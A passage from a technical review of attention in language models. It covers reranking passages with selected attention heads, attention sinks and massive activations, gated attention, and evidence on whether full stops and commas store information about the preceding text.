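Tran and colleagues compared three sets of heads on fifteen BEIR collections, reordering the top 40 documents from a dense retriever whose own order scored 49.1. They applied the empty-query correction in every case. The scores are average nDCG@10:

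| Model | All heads | QR heads | CoRe heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Granite-3.2 8B | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

On every model, reading only the CoRe heads beats reading all heads, by 1.9 to 3.2 points. (The fifteen scores listed for Granite's CoRe heads average 50.6, which would make its gain 1.5.) The CoRe heads' lead over QR heads is less secure because much of it comes from Quora, a collection where the task is to find questions with the same meaning. Without Quora, the lead falls from 2.0 points to 1.2 with Mistral and from 0.8 to 0.3 with Llama.

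Selecting heads also helped where ICR had done worst. ICR with Llama had lowered the average with the stronger retriever, but CoRe heads raised it slightly, from 55.4 to 56.0. On six collections with Llama-3.3 70B, all heads scored 43.5, QR heads 46.6 and CoRe heads 48.5. The selected heads were more accurate than the full set when a short relevant document competed with a long irrelevant one.

Yan and colleagues found that attention heads mostly make the same mistakes, so adding more heads does little to cancel them out. The best head in Qwen3-4B placed 55% of relevant passages in its top three. A second head of equal accuracy with unrelated errors would catch about 55% of the passages that the best head missed, but the other heads typically caught only 8% to 9% of them. The retriever's ranking caught 24%. Summing the attention of the top 16 heads gave worse results than summing the top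 two, and summing the top 64 gave even worse results. The shared mistakes are perhaps the best argument against reading every head, because they explain why a larger sum does not average out the noise.

### Training the model to rank with a few heads

If a few heads already rank passages well, training should improve them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built QRRanker this way in *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*. They selected 16 QR heads in Qwen3-4B using 1,000 questions about books and film scripts, then trained the whole model so that those heads would give relevant passages more attention than irrelevant ones. To compute the training loss, they rescaled the scores for each question to a fixed range and took the negative logarithm of a fraction like the one in the CoRe score.

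The next table shows the percentage of relevant passages that reached the top three. Answering the questions in MuSiQue and HotpotQA requires several Wikipedia passages. The questions in NarrativeQA and DetectiveQA are about long stories, and those in LoCoMo are about long conversations.

| Collection | Retriever | 16 heads, untrained | QRRanker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 54.4 | 63.1 | 70.2 |
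| HotpotQA | 82.9 | 90.2 | 95.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 21.3 | 24.3 | 28.1 |
| DetectiveQA | 19.8 | 23.7 | 29.6 |
| LoCoMo | 76.0 | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The untrained heads improved on the retriever on every dataset, and on LoCoMo they did almost as well as the trained system. On the two story collections, training contributed at least as much as selecting the heads.

Training also makes the choice of heads less important. When Li and colleagues trained with heads from layers 17 to 24 instead, few of which were original QR heads, the NarrativeQA score fell only from 28.9% to 28.2%. Heads from layers 10 to 17 reached only 24.5%. QRRanker's success is therefore good evidence that a few heads are enough for ranking, but weaker evidence that the original QR heads are special.

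Re3Rank, which Yan and colleagues published in November 2026, reads only two heads. One copy of the model writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning about the question and the candidate passages. A second copy reads the same input followed by the reasoning, and Re3Rank ranks the passages by the attention they receive from the reasoning's tokens. The reasoning can name people or facts that are needed to find the answer but missing from the question.

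On nine benchmarks, Re3Rank with Qwen3-4B averaged an nDCG@10 of 82.2, compared with 79.1 for QRRanker and 70.3 for the retriever. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 79.7. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger proprietary model, scored 84.9 when it wrote out a ranking. But it took at least five seconds per question, while the 4-billion-parameter Re3Rank took 0.8 seconds when it processed fifty questions at a time.

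Yan and colleagues also measure how much each change contributed to the improvement. Using the attention from the question in two heads of an ordinary model, before any training, raised the retriever's score from 70.3 to 76.1. Training raised it to 80.3, and replacing the question with the reasoning raised it to 82.2. The two untrained heads therefore account for almost half of the total gain.

### Passage length in the trained systems

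QRRanker and Re3Rank still add up attention over all the tokens in a passage, and neither divides by the passage's length or subtracts the score the passage gets with an empty query. A head that responds to relevance may give extra weight to only a few tokens, and then summing adds little length bias. But if the head also gives a small weight to every token, a long passage still scores higher because of its length.

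Neither system's results show how much passage length matters. Li and colleagues tested the effect of candidate order by shuffling the candidates, which lowered the HotpotQA result from 95.1% to 91.7%, but their main experiments include no similar test for length. Yan and colleagues report none either. Both cut books into pieces of about 200 tokens, and average passage length in Re3Rank's nine benchmarks ranged from 118 to 261 tokens. Passages from the same book were nearly all equally long, so length could give none of them much advantage, and training on them would do little to teach the model to ignore length.

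Li and colleagues also tried scoring passages by their highest attention weights instead of the sum, and this performed about as well. A maximum should grow much less than a sum as a passage gets longer, so this version might be safer for documents of very different lengths. The passages tested were similar in length, so the results cannot show whether it is.

### Labelled data and differences between tasks

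Unlike ICR, all these methods need examples with labelled relevant passages. This takes little work, since a search uses about 70 to 1,000 examples and is needed only once for each model. But the labels define what counts as relevant, and heads that work well for one kind of question may work less well for another. CoRe heads chosen using Natural Questions did slightly worse than all heads on FEVER, the fact-checking collection, with both Llama (88.4 against 89.2) and Granite (86.2 against 88.0).

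The differences were larger on Quora, where the retriever's order scored 86.7. With Qwen3-4B, all heads scored 71.3, QR heads 61.0 and CoRe heads 81.2, so selecting heads by the QR score made the ranking much worse. The advantage of CoRe heads also depended on the temperature. With Llama, they scored 82.3 at the temperature that Tran and colleagues chose, but 74.5 at either of the lower temperatures they tried, about the same as QR heads. As with ArguAna, the general instruction was partly responsible for the low scores. When Tran and colleagues told the model to find a question with the same meaning, CoRe heads scored between 87.3 and 89.2 with the three models tested, better than the retriever.

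On Climate-FEVER, which asks for evidence about claims on climate change, no set of heads came close to the retriever's 30.3. CoRe heads scored between 21.0 and 24.5 across the four models. Tran and colleagues suspect the instruction caused the low scores here too, though they did not test another. GPT-4's written rankings scored only 24.3, so the problem is not specific to attention.

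## The case that punctuation draws attention because little is read there

Subtracting the attention from an empty query and reading only a few heads are both ways to remove attention that is unrelated to relevance. Neither explains why a trained model attends to commas and full stops at the expense of words. One explanation is that punctuation passes on very little information, so attending to it has little effect. The weights in each head must sum to one even when nothing in the input is relevant to that head, and putting the surplus on punctuation would do almost no harm.

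### Weights that have to go somewhere

Attention heads can have narrow functions. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined BERT, an early language model that reads a whole text at once instead of generating it from left to right. One of its 144 heads links direct objects to their verbs. In "sang a ballad" it would attend from "ballad" to "sang", and in tests it picked the right verb for 87% of objects. But the head must also produce attention weights for "a", which is not an object. The softmax makes these weights sum to one, so they cannot all be zero. If the head spread them evenly, it would mix an average of the whole sentence into the representation of "a", where that average is not useful.

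Tokens other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in this head. [SEP] is a meaningless separator that BERT's input format adds after each passage. Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to it serves as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. When they ran 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia text of up to 128 tokens through the model, the two [SEP] tokens got more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. In the deepest layers, many heads attended to full stops and commas instead.

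Clark and colleagues doubted that [SEP] holds a summary of the passage for other tokens to read. To build one, [SEP] would have to attend to the words it summarizes, but more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP]. They also calculated how sensitive BERT's predictions were to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, changing that attention would make very little difference to the predictions.

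Both arguments are about [SEP], so applying them to punctuation takes a further step. Clark and colleagues suggested only that BERT might treat full stops and commas differently because they are the most common tokens in the data after "the". *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) connects punctuation to [SEP] more closely. It examined versions of BERT trained further on particular tasks, in which the final vector of a token called [CLS] is used to produce the answer. In the last layer, [CLS] attended most to [SEP] on most tasks, but on three tasks it attended most to punctuation. This suggests that punctuation marks can take over the role of [SEP], although the evidence comes from manual inspection.

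### A large weight on a small vector

A weight of 0.8 matters little if it multiplies a vector that is close to zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured how much each token adds to a head's output. They wrote the output for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight it receives. The matrix $W^V$ and the constant $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ converts it into the form the head passes on. The contribution of token $j$ is the length of $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, which is its weight multiplied by the length of $f(x_j)$.

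Suppose a head attends to the three tokens of "Elvis sang." with these invented numbers:

| Token | Weight | $f(x)$ | Weight × $f(x)$ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elvis | 0.1 | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 |
| sang | 0.1 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 |
| . | 0.8 | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.024, 0.032) | 0.04 |
| Output | 1.0 | | (0.084, 0.272) | 0.28 |

The full stop has eight times the weight of "Elvis" but contributes only a fifth as much to the output. The lengths do not add up to the length of the output because the vectors point in different directions. The full stop's weight also affects how strongly the head acts. If the head split all its weight equally between the two words, its output would be (0.3, 1.2), more than four times as long. ICR, which ignores value vectors, would count the full stop's 0.8 as evidence that the passage is relevant.

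Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT with 992 pieces of Wikipedia text. Separators and punctuation had large weights, as Clark and colleagues had found, but generally contributed little. The next table shows the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector $f(x)$. A negative correlation means tokens with larger weights tend to have shorter vectors.

| Token | Correlation |
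|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

This is good evidence that BERT puts attention on [SEP] while reading little from it. It is weaker evidence about commas and full stops, for which a correlation of −0.25 leaves many heavily weighted marks with vectors of ordinary length. The example above is also extreme for BERT. For a token with a weight of 0.1 to contribute more than one with a weight of 0.8, its vector must be over eight times as long. Lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable head, but on average they varied by only about 22% around the head's mean. A typical comma in BERT probably contributes less than its weight suggests, but still well above zero.

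### Sinks at the start of the input

Models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and Llama, do not need a separator after every passage. Most of their surplus attention goes to the first token, the only one that every later token can attend to. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens attention sinks and compared two small models, one trained with an extra, dedicated token at the start of every text. In that model, attention consistently concentrated on the extra token across layers and heads, and the other early tokens received less. The training loss of the two models fell at a similar rate. The extra token had no content, so these results would be surprising if attention to the first words had been supplying important information.

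Sinks can receive most of a model's attention. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found that the first position receives 40% of all attention in GPT-2, 49% in Qwen-3-14B and 65% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that these tokens stand out after the first few layers because a few entries in their vectors are thousands of times larger than the rest. For a short sentence, a middle layer of Llama 2 7B had about 40,000 entries, with a median size of 0.2. At most four were massive, and the largest was about 2,000. Once these values appeared, most of the attention went to the tokens that had them.

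Some of the tokens with massive activations were punctuation marks. GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B had these activations only at the first token. Llama 2 7B also had them at the first full stop or newline. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B had them at the first token, at delimiters including commas, and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that delimiters are suitable places for such values because they carry little meaning that could be lost.

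The model depends on these values, but not for information about the text. Setting them to zero in one layer of Llama 2 7B reduced its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, while replacing them with their averages over other texts left it at 69%. In the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the combined contribution of "Summer" and the first full stop to the attention output was almost the same for every token. Attention to a sink therefore adds a nearly constant term, which cannot help the model identify which of forty passages answers the question.

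*House of Cards* (2024) provides direct evidence that a full stop can substitute for a token at the start. It found massive activations in Mistral 7B at the first full stop rather than at the first position. When the input began with the special token that marks the beginning of a text, the massive activations moved from the full stop to that token. When the special token came after the full stop, both had them. The full stop apparently served as the sink only when no better candidate came before it.

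These sinks can explain little of the punctuation bias in rankings. An ICR prompt opens with an instruction, so its first full stop or newline normally comes before any of the passages. A sink there leaves less attention for all the passages but gives none of them an advantage. In models with massive activations at several delimiters, some of those delimiters could fall within a passage, but Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Mixtral, a larger relative of Mistral 7B, most of the tokens with massive activations came early in an input of 4,096 tokens.

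### Why sinks form

By April 2026, when Su, Zhang and colleagues published *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, one widely discussed explanation of sinks was that attention weights must sum to one. This explains why a model would benefit from having a token to absorb spare attention, but not how a particular token comes to do so.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is the same function of its vector in every prompt. This function turns the vector towards a direction that an early layer amplifies enormously. The token's identity hardly matters, since at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position in seven models.

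A full stop or newline can also come to be processed much like a first token. Its vector is unusually large after the normalization step in the earliest layers, so many heads make it attend mostly to itself, whatever came before. It then goes through nearly the same fixed transformation, and the same layer amplifies it.

Normalization also explains why there is so little to read at such a token. Before each attention step, the model divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries. Take two invented vectors with four entries each, with massive values about the size of those in Llama 2 7B:

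| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | (2600, −1500, 0.3, 0.1) | (1.732, −0.999, 0.0002, 0.0001) |
| . | (2600, −1500, −0.2, 0.4) | (1.732, −0.999, −0.0001, 0.0003) |

The two tokens differed only in their third and fourth entries, which are now thousands of times smaller than the entries they share. The heads compute both key and value vectors from these nearly identical inputs, so a full stop of this kind could hardly pass on information about the sentence before it, which is the role full stops have in the rival account of punctuation.

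Sinks can also form without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. In one, they replaced the normalization step with a function that treats each entry separately. That version's largest activation was 153, compared with 3,818 in the standard version, yet sinks were more widespread by a common measure (61%, compared with 46%).

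Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, identified a different mechanism in GPT-2, an older design that adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. Later tokens gave the first position an average weight of 0.563 in the layers tested. Erasing the first token's own vector while keeping its position vector left this weight at 0.561, but giving the first token the second token's position vector reduced it to 0.017. Many newer models have attention sinks despite lacking one or more of the components that GPT-2 needs for this mechanism.

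Attention sinks repeatedly develop in models with different designs, which is a strong argument that they serve a general function. But the mechanisms behind them vary, so a comma in the middle of a passage may not attract attention for the same reason as the first token.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B sent their attention in passages from four novels. About 60% went to sinks, which Oskin defined to include the first 64 positions and all newlines. In the two layers tested, spreading a head's share of this attention evenly over the 64 most recent tokens did more damage than removing the head's output. This suggests that sinks hold attention that would do harm if it were spread indiscriminately over other tokens.

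Heads differ greatly in how often they are idle. In Oskin's count, the median head put at least 90% of its weight on sinks for 3.8% of tokens, while a quarter of the heads did so for more than 22.6%. Using every head therefore mixes heads that are active most of the time with others that are often idle, which may be one reason selecting heads improves rankings.

### Ordinary full stops and commas

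Most of this evidence is about a few tokens near the start of the input, but a set of retrieved passages can contain hundreds of full stops. Adler and colleagues measured attention to boundary tokens, which are mostly newlines and punctuation marks, while investigating why their method for predicting average token vectors failed in Llama-3.2-3B. Boundary tokens received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens. But in the entries where massive activations occur, their median size was 0.71, almost the same as the 0.73 for content tokens. They also received attention from different tokens than the first position did.

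Oskin's results for newlines in Mistral 7B are similar. In an early layer, the vector of the first newline was 712 times as long as the median token's, even though the input also contained the special beginning token. The second, third and tenth newlines had vectors of ordinary length, and the median length across 502 newlines was also ordinary.

So ordinary punctuation does not simply behave like the first-token sink. Su and colleagues cite a criterion that counts a token as a sink only if it receives a large multiple of the average attention, for example 1,000 times. (No token can reach that multiple in an input of fewer than 1,000 tokens, even if it receives all the attention.) A boundary token with 1.7 times the attention of a content token falls far short of that threshold.

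Adler and colleagues did not compare value vectors, so their result does not prove that the model reads anything important at boundary tokens, which may have small value vectors, as [SEP] does in BERT. The absence of massive activations is weak evidence by itself, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues produced sinks almost without them, though in models designed differently from Llama. The difference in where the attention comes from is stronger evidence. If boundary tokens were just overflow for the first position, the same tokens should attend to both.

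The result also allows a rough estimate of the punctuation bias. Suppose each content token gets one unit of attention and each boundary token gets 1.55, the middle of the measured range. A 100-token passage then gets 105.5 units if it has ten boundary tokens and 111 if it has twenty, about 5% more. This advantage is small, but it could change the order of passages in the middle of the input, which Wang and colleagues found have nearly identical scores. The true effect on a ranking may be larger or smaller, because the attention was measured within ordinary web text, not from a search query to a set of passages.

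Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, offer another explanation, that the attention a punctuation mark receives is proportional to how common the mark is in the training text. They studied NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, and measured how much attention each part of an English sentence received while the model translated it into four African languages:

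| Translation into | Content | Punctuation | Language tags | Special tokens, mainly the end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Kikuyu | 9.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 86.6% |
| Somali | 13.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 82.3% |
| Luo | 9.2% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 85.7% |

The end marker is the main sink here. Punctuation received only about 3% of the total attention, but that was 17% to 25% of the attention to punctuation and content combined. The sentences averaged 22 tokens, so if a typical one has two punctuation marks, each mark received two to three times as much attention as a content token. This is somewhat more than Adler and colleagues found in Llama, though the models are very different.

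Testing the claim about frequency would require comparing common punctuation marks with rare ones, which none of these figures does. Kobayashi and colleagues examined word frequency in BERT and found that a word's frequency rank, with 1 as the most common, had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector $f(x)$ but only 0.06 with its attention weight. When they left out punctuation and special tokens, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. In BERT, common tokens contribute less because their vectors are shorter, and their weights are not consistently higher. Frequency could therefore explain why little is read at a comma, but it does not explain why the comma gets so much attention.

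Punctuation has a larger role in some models that work without a causal mask. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start from fully masked text and fill it in over many steps, with attention running in both directions. In LLaDA-8B, sinks consistently formed on full stops, commas, spaces and end markers, and they moved as the model filled in the text. Blocking attention to the sinks made these diffusion models only slightly worse, whereas models that generate text from left to right usually fail badly without their sinks.

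This fits the resting-place account, since removing a token that supplies important information should do more harm. Rulli and colleagues still interpret the punctuation sinks as structural reference points. Which tokens become sinks also varies within this family of models. In Dream-7B, whose training began from a left-to-right model, the sinks depended mostly on a token's position rather than its identity.

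### Models that can do without a sink

If sinks exist because weights must sum to one, a model without that restriction should not need them. A simple way to lift it is to give each head a learned number $s$ that takes part in the softmax but belongs to no token:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, include a term of this kind. In this report's first worked example, the exponentials for the four tokens added up to 15.59 and the full stop had a weight of 0.288. With $s = 4$, the full stop's weight falls to 0.064 and the four weights sum to 0.22, so the remaining 0.78 is not assigned to any token.

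The extra term shrinks every weight in a head by the same proportion, so on its own it cannot change how that head ranks passages. It could still improve a ranking that sums many heads, because a head with nothing relevant to read would add less to every passage's score. Only training the model with the term in place could change how much attention full stops get relative to words.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea on GPT-2. They gave each attention head an extra learned key vector and value vector, which act like an additional token that is always available. The modified model performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations, while a version with an ordinary extra token at the start of the input still had them. This supports the view that the model had been using real tokens to supply a constant, though GPT-2 is very small by current standards.

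In gated attention, the weights still sum to one, but the model multiplies the head's output by a gate, a number computed from the current token that can be close to zero. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reported no attention sink in models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found weaker sinks and smaller massive activations in a gated version of Pythia-410M.

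Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared several kinds of gate. Sinks disappeared when each head, or each entry of its output, had its own gate that depended on the token's current state. A single gate for all heads was less effective, and gates that depended only on the token's position or initial vector left strong sinks in place. This is perhaps the best evidence for the no-op explanation, because the gates that removed sinks could switch off one head in one context, which is the function that the explanation assigns to sinks.

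Not every gate has this effect. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a small pilot in which a gate reduced the average largest activation by 52%, from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention to sinks fell by only 17%, which was within the variation between training runs. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Smaller activations therefore don't guarantee that attention has moved elsewhere.

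Nearly all these results are for the first token, for sinks in general or for the largest activation in the input, and do not give separate figures for punctuation. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) does include a full stop. It examined models that replace most of their attention layers with a kind that needs less computation and does not use a softmax. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", massive activations appeared mainly at "Summer" and the first full stop. When softmax layers were rare, the activations rose just before each softmax layer and fell again after it, as one would expect if they prepare a sink. But this is one text of eight tokens, and it again concerns the first full stop rather than later ones.

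A better test would repeat the boundary-token measurement in two models that differ only in whether their heads have gates. If ordinary punctuation draws extra attention because heads have to put surplus weight somewhere, that extra attention should shrink in the gated model. If punctuation still gets 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as content tokens, surplus weight cannot be the main reason. The comparison would have to count each head in proportion to how far its gate is open, because the attention weights in a closed head have almost no effect on the model and could fall anywhere.

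## The case that punctuation stores information about the preceding text

A full stop comes at the end of a sentence, so a model can use that position to collect information from the sentence. If it does, attention to the full stop may be a way of retrieving that information. The resting-place account, by contrast, holds that the model gets very little information from the full stop.

In the earlier input "Elvis sang. Who", the causal mask lets "Elvis" attend only to itself, while the full stop can attend to the whole sentence. In the first layer, the full stop's value vector depends only on the full stop, so "Who" can't get any information about Elvis from it. But in the same layer, the full stop attends to "Elvis" and "sang", and the model adds the result to the full stop's vector. From the second layer on, the full stop's value vector can contain information about both words, and "Who"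 can get that information from one token instead of two. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, call the full stop a natural place for this because it is the earliest position from which the whole sentence is visible.

Evidence for this view can support three different claims. The first is that the full stop's vector stores information about the preceding text, meaning that a separate program can recover it. The second is that the model uses this information, meaning that its answers depend on it. The third is that attention to the full stop rises when the preceding sentence matters for the query. A ranking method needs the third claim to be true, but that claim has the least evidence.

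### What a full stop contains

McCoy and colleagues tested whether seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, store a short text in the vector of its final full stop. They gave each model a text, took that vector at one of five layers, and trained a small separate network to write out the text from the vector alone. An answer counted as correct only if every word was right and in the right place.

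With simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet.", the network made no mistakes for any model or layer. There were about 100,000 possible sentences, and confusing the spy with the poet would have counted as an error. Accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for sentences with more varied grammar.

They also looked at how the vector stores the words. They approximated it with a formula:

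$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for the $i$-th word and $r_i$ is a vector for its position. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and $W$ and $b$ convert the sum into a vector of the right size. The approximation worked well when $r_i$ gave the word's place counted from both ends of the sentence, but much less well when it gave the word's grammatical role. These full stops therefore seem to hold something more like a list of words in order, so "summary" may be a misleading word for it.

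Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, ran a similar test on ordinary text. They combined a token's vectors from all layers into one and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct everything before that token. The score for token $i$ is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the combined vector and $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens. A lower score means that the vector contains more of the preceding text. In random pieces of Wikipedia, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores in every model tested from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Nouns had some of the highest.

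The result for determiners complicates the explanation based on sentence endings, because "the" usually comes in the middle of a sentence. Perhaps determiners and punctuation both store context because they have little meaning of their own, which leaves more room for it in their vectors. A similar explanation has been proposed for the massive activations found at some delimiters, so the same property could make a token suitable for storing context or for carrying a massive activation.

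Neither experiment shows that the model uses the information the separate network recovered. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this about their full-stop test. In a further experiment, they replaced gpt-oss-20b's vectors with approximations and checked the model's own answers, but they replaced the vectors for nearly all input tokens at once, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the full stops.

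### Deleting punctuation from the text

The simplest way to find out whether a model needs punctuation is to delete it. Razzhigaev and colleagues did this on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong hides a few facts in up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, no punctuation | BABILong, original | BABILong, no punctuation |
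|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 37.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 33.3 |

The average loss was 1.1 points on MMLU and 3.9 on BABILong. Deleting common function words such as "the" and "and" lowered scores more, by 5.3 and 5.8 points.

The larger loss on long inputs fits the idea that full stops help a model find distant facts. But deleting a full stop from the text also hides where the sentence ends and produces text unlike most of what the model saw in training, which a person would also find harder to read. The experiment therefore shows that punctuation in the input is useful, but provides little evidence about what the vectors store.

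### Keeping only the separators

*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) leaves the text intact but removes most of it from the model's memory. It keeps the stored key and value vectors of only the first few tokens, the most recent tokens and all separators, such as full stops, commas, question marks and newlines, so later tokens cannot attend to anything else. If the model still works, the separators may hold information from the missing words.

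They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retraining it, using MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For comparison, they tried StreamingLLM, a method that keeps only the first and most recent tokens, and a version that keeps every fourth or fifth token instead of the separators. The table shows accuracy and the share of the KV cache that each version used:

| Tokens kept, besides the first three | GSM8K | Cache | MMLU | Cache |
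|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.8 | 100% | 65.7 | 100% |
| Separators and the latest 256 | 77.2 | 47% | 64.7 | 45% |
| Every fourth token and the latest 256 | 72.7 | 49% | 62.9 | 53% |
| Every fifth token and the latest 256 | 70.4 | 46% | 62.3 | 50% |
| The latest 380 | 70.9 | 48% | 63.4 | 53% |

Separators preserved almost all of the model's accuracy, and they did better than an equal or larger number of other tokens. The choice of separators also mattered. Reducing the set to four types left the GSM8K score at 76.7, but reducing it to two lowered the score to 70.7, even though the cache shrank by only 1.5 percentage points.

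This is impressive for a method that ignores what the words mean, but the results do not show that the model can recover a particular fact from a distant full stop. A maths problem and its solution probably fit within the latest 256 tokens in most cases, so the more distant separators would come mainly from the eight solved examples at the start of the prompt. The model may need only a rough idea of those examples.

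The other reason is that removing a token from the cache changes the weights of all the remaining tokens. If a full stop had been absorbing most of a head's attention, that weight would move to other tokens and the head's output could become much larger, which could hurt performance even if the full stop stored almost nothing. Keeping separators may therefore help because they hold information or because they absorb surplus attention. All the versions in the table keep the first three tokens, which should absorb much of that surplus, so the second explanation is unlikely to account for the whole benefit, but it still leaves the size of the storage effect uncertain.

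Hiding a short fact in a long text should be a more direct test. Chen, Shi and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually found the fact even though their method had discarded most of its tokens. However, they kept full attention in the first two and last two layers, where the model could still read those tokens directly. They also kept the latest 2,048 tokens.

They also trained small models from scratch with this restriction. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a 160-million-parameter model that could see the separators and the latest 64 tokens scored 80.1%. One that could not see the separators scored 75.8%, and a normal model scored 81.5%. A model can evidently learn to store useful information in separators when forced to, but this does not show that ordinary models do so.

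### Erasing and swapping the vectors

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) changed the vectors directly. They further trained three small models on short logic puzzles: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), a DeepSeek model (1.3 billion) and a Gemma model (2 billion). A typical prompt is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

At one layer at a time, they set the vectors of all full stops and question marks to zero. If accuracy collapsed, those tokens were necessary at that layer. They then set all the other vectors to zero instead, and concluded that the punctuation was sufficient if accuracy stayed high.

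| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | None |

The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence about full stops than it seems. In the model's last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. In prompts like the example, the question mark is the final token, where this type of model normally forms its answer, so any word in that position might have been just as important. The full stops were necessary in the first five layers but not sufficient. Setting a vector to zero is also a crude intervention, since it can do damage by producing a value the model never normally encounters.

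Chauhan and colleagues avoided that problem by swapping vectors between prompts. For example, if one prompt began "Dave is nice." and another began "Ben is purple.", they replaced the vector of the first full stop in the Dave prompt with the one from the Ben prompt, then asked "Is Ben purple?" If the model answered as though the Dave prompt had contained "Ben is purple", the full stop must have carried that information.

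In the DeepSeek model, this worked in about 20% of cases at most layers but in about 60% at layer 4, which was also the peak in GPT-2. Swapping the words of the sentence instead worked well in the earliest layers and then stopped working. In GPT-2, that decline ended at layer 4, where swapping the full stop worked best. This suggests that the information moves from the words to the full stop in the first few layers and then moves elsewhere.

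In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect at any layer, which is the clearest known failure to reproduce the pattern. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that this could be due to the length of input the models can handle or to Gemma's training, in which it learned to imitate a larger model, but comparing three models that differ in so many ways cannot establish the cause.

### Swapping values while holding the weights fixed

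All these interventions can change both where the model attends and what information it gets there. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) separated the two effects by giving Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, stories about two people with opposite tastes. In one story, John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible. Mary loves parties, and joins them whenever possible. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to continue "John feels very". The paper measured how much higher the model scored the right word, "nervous", than the wrong one, "excited".

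They then replaced value vectors in the original story with those from a story in which the tastes were reversed, keeping every attention weight at its original value so the model could not attend elsewhere. Swapping the values of the words in "John hates parties" and its counterpart reduced the score difference by 38%. Swapping only those of the two commas after these phrases reduced it by 37%, and swapping both reduced it by 75%. The commas contributed about as much to the answer as the words.

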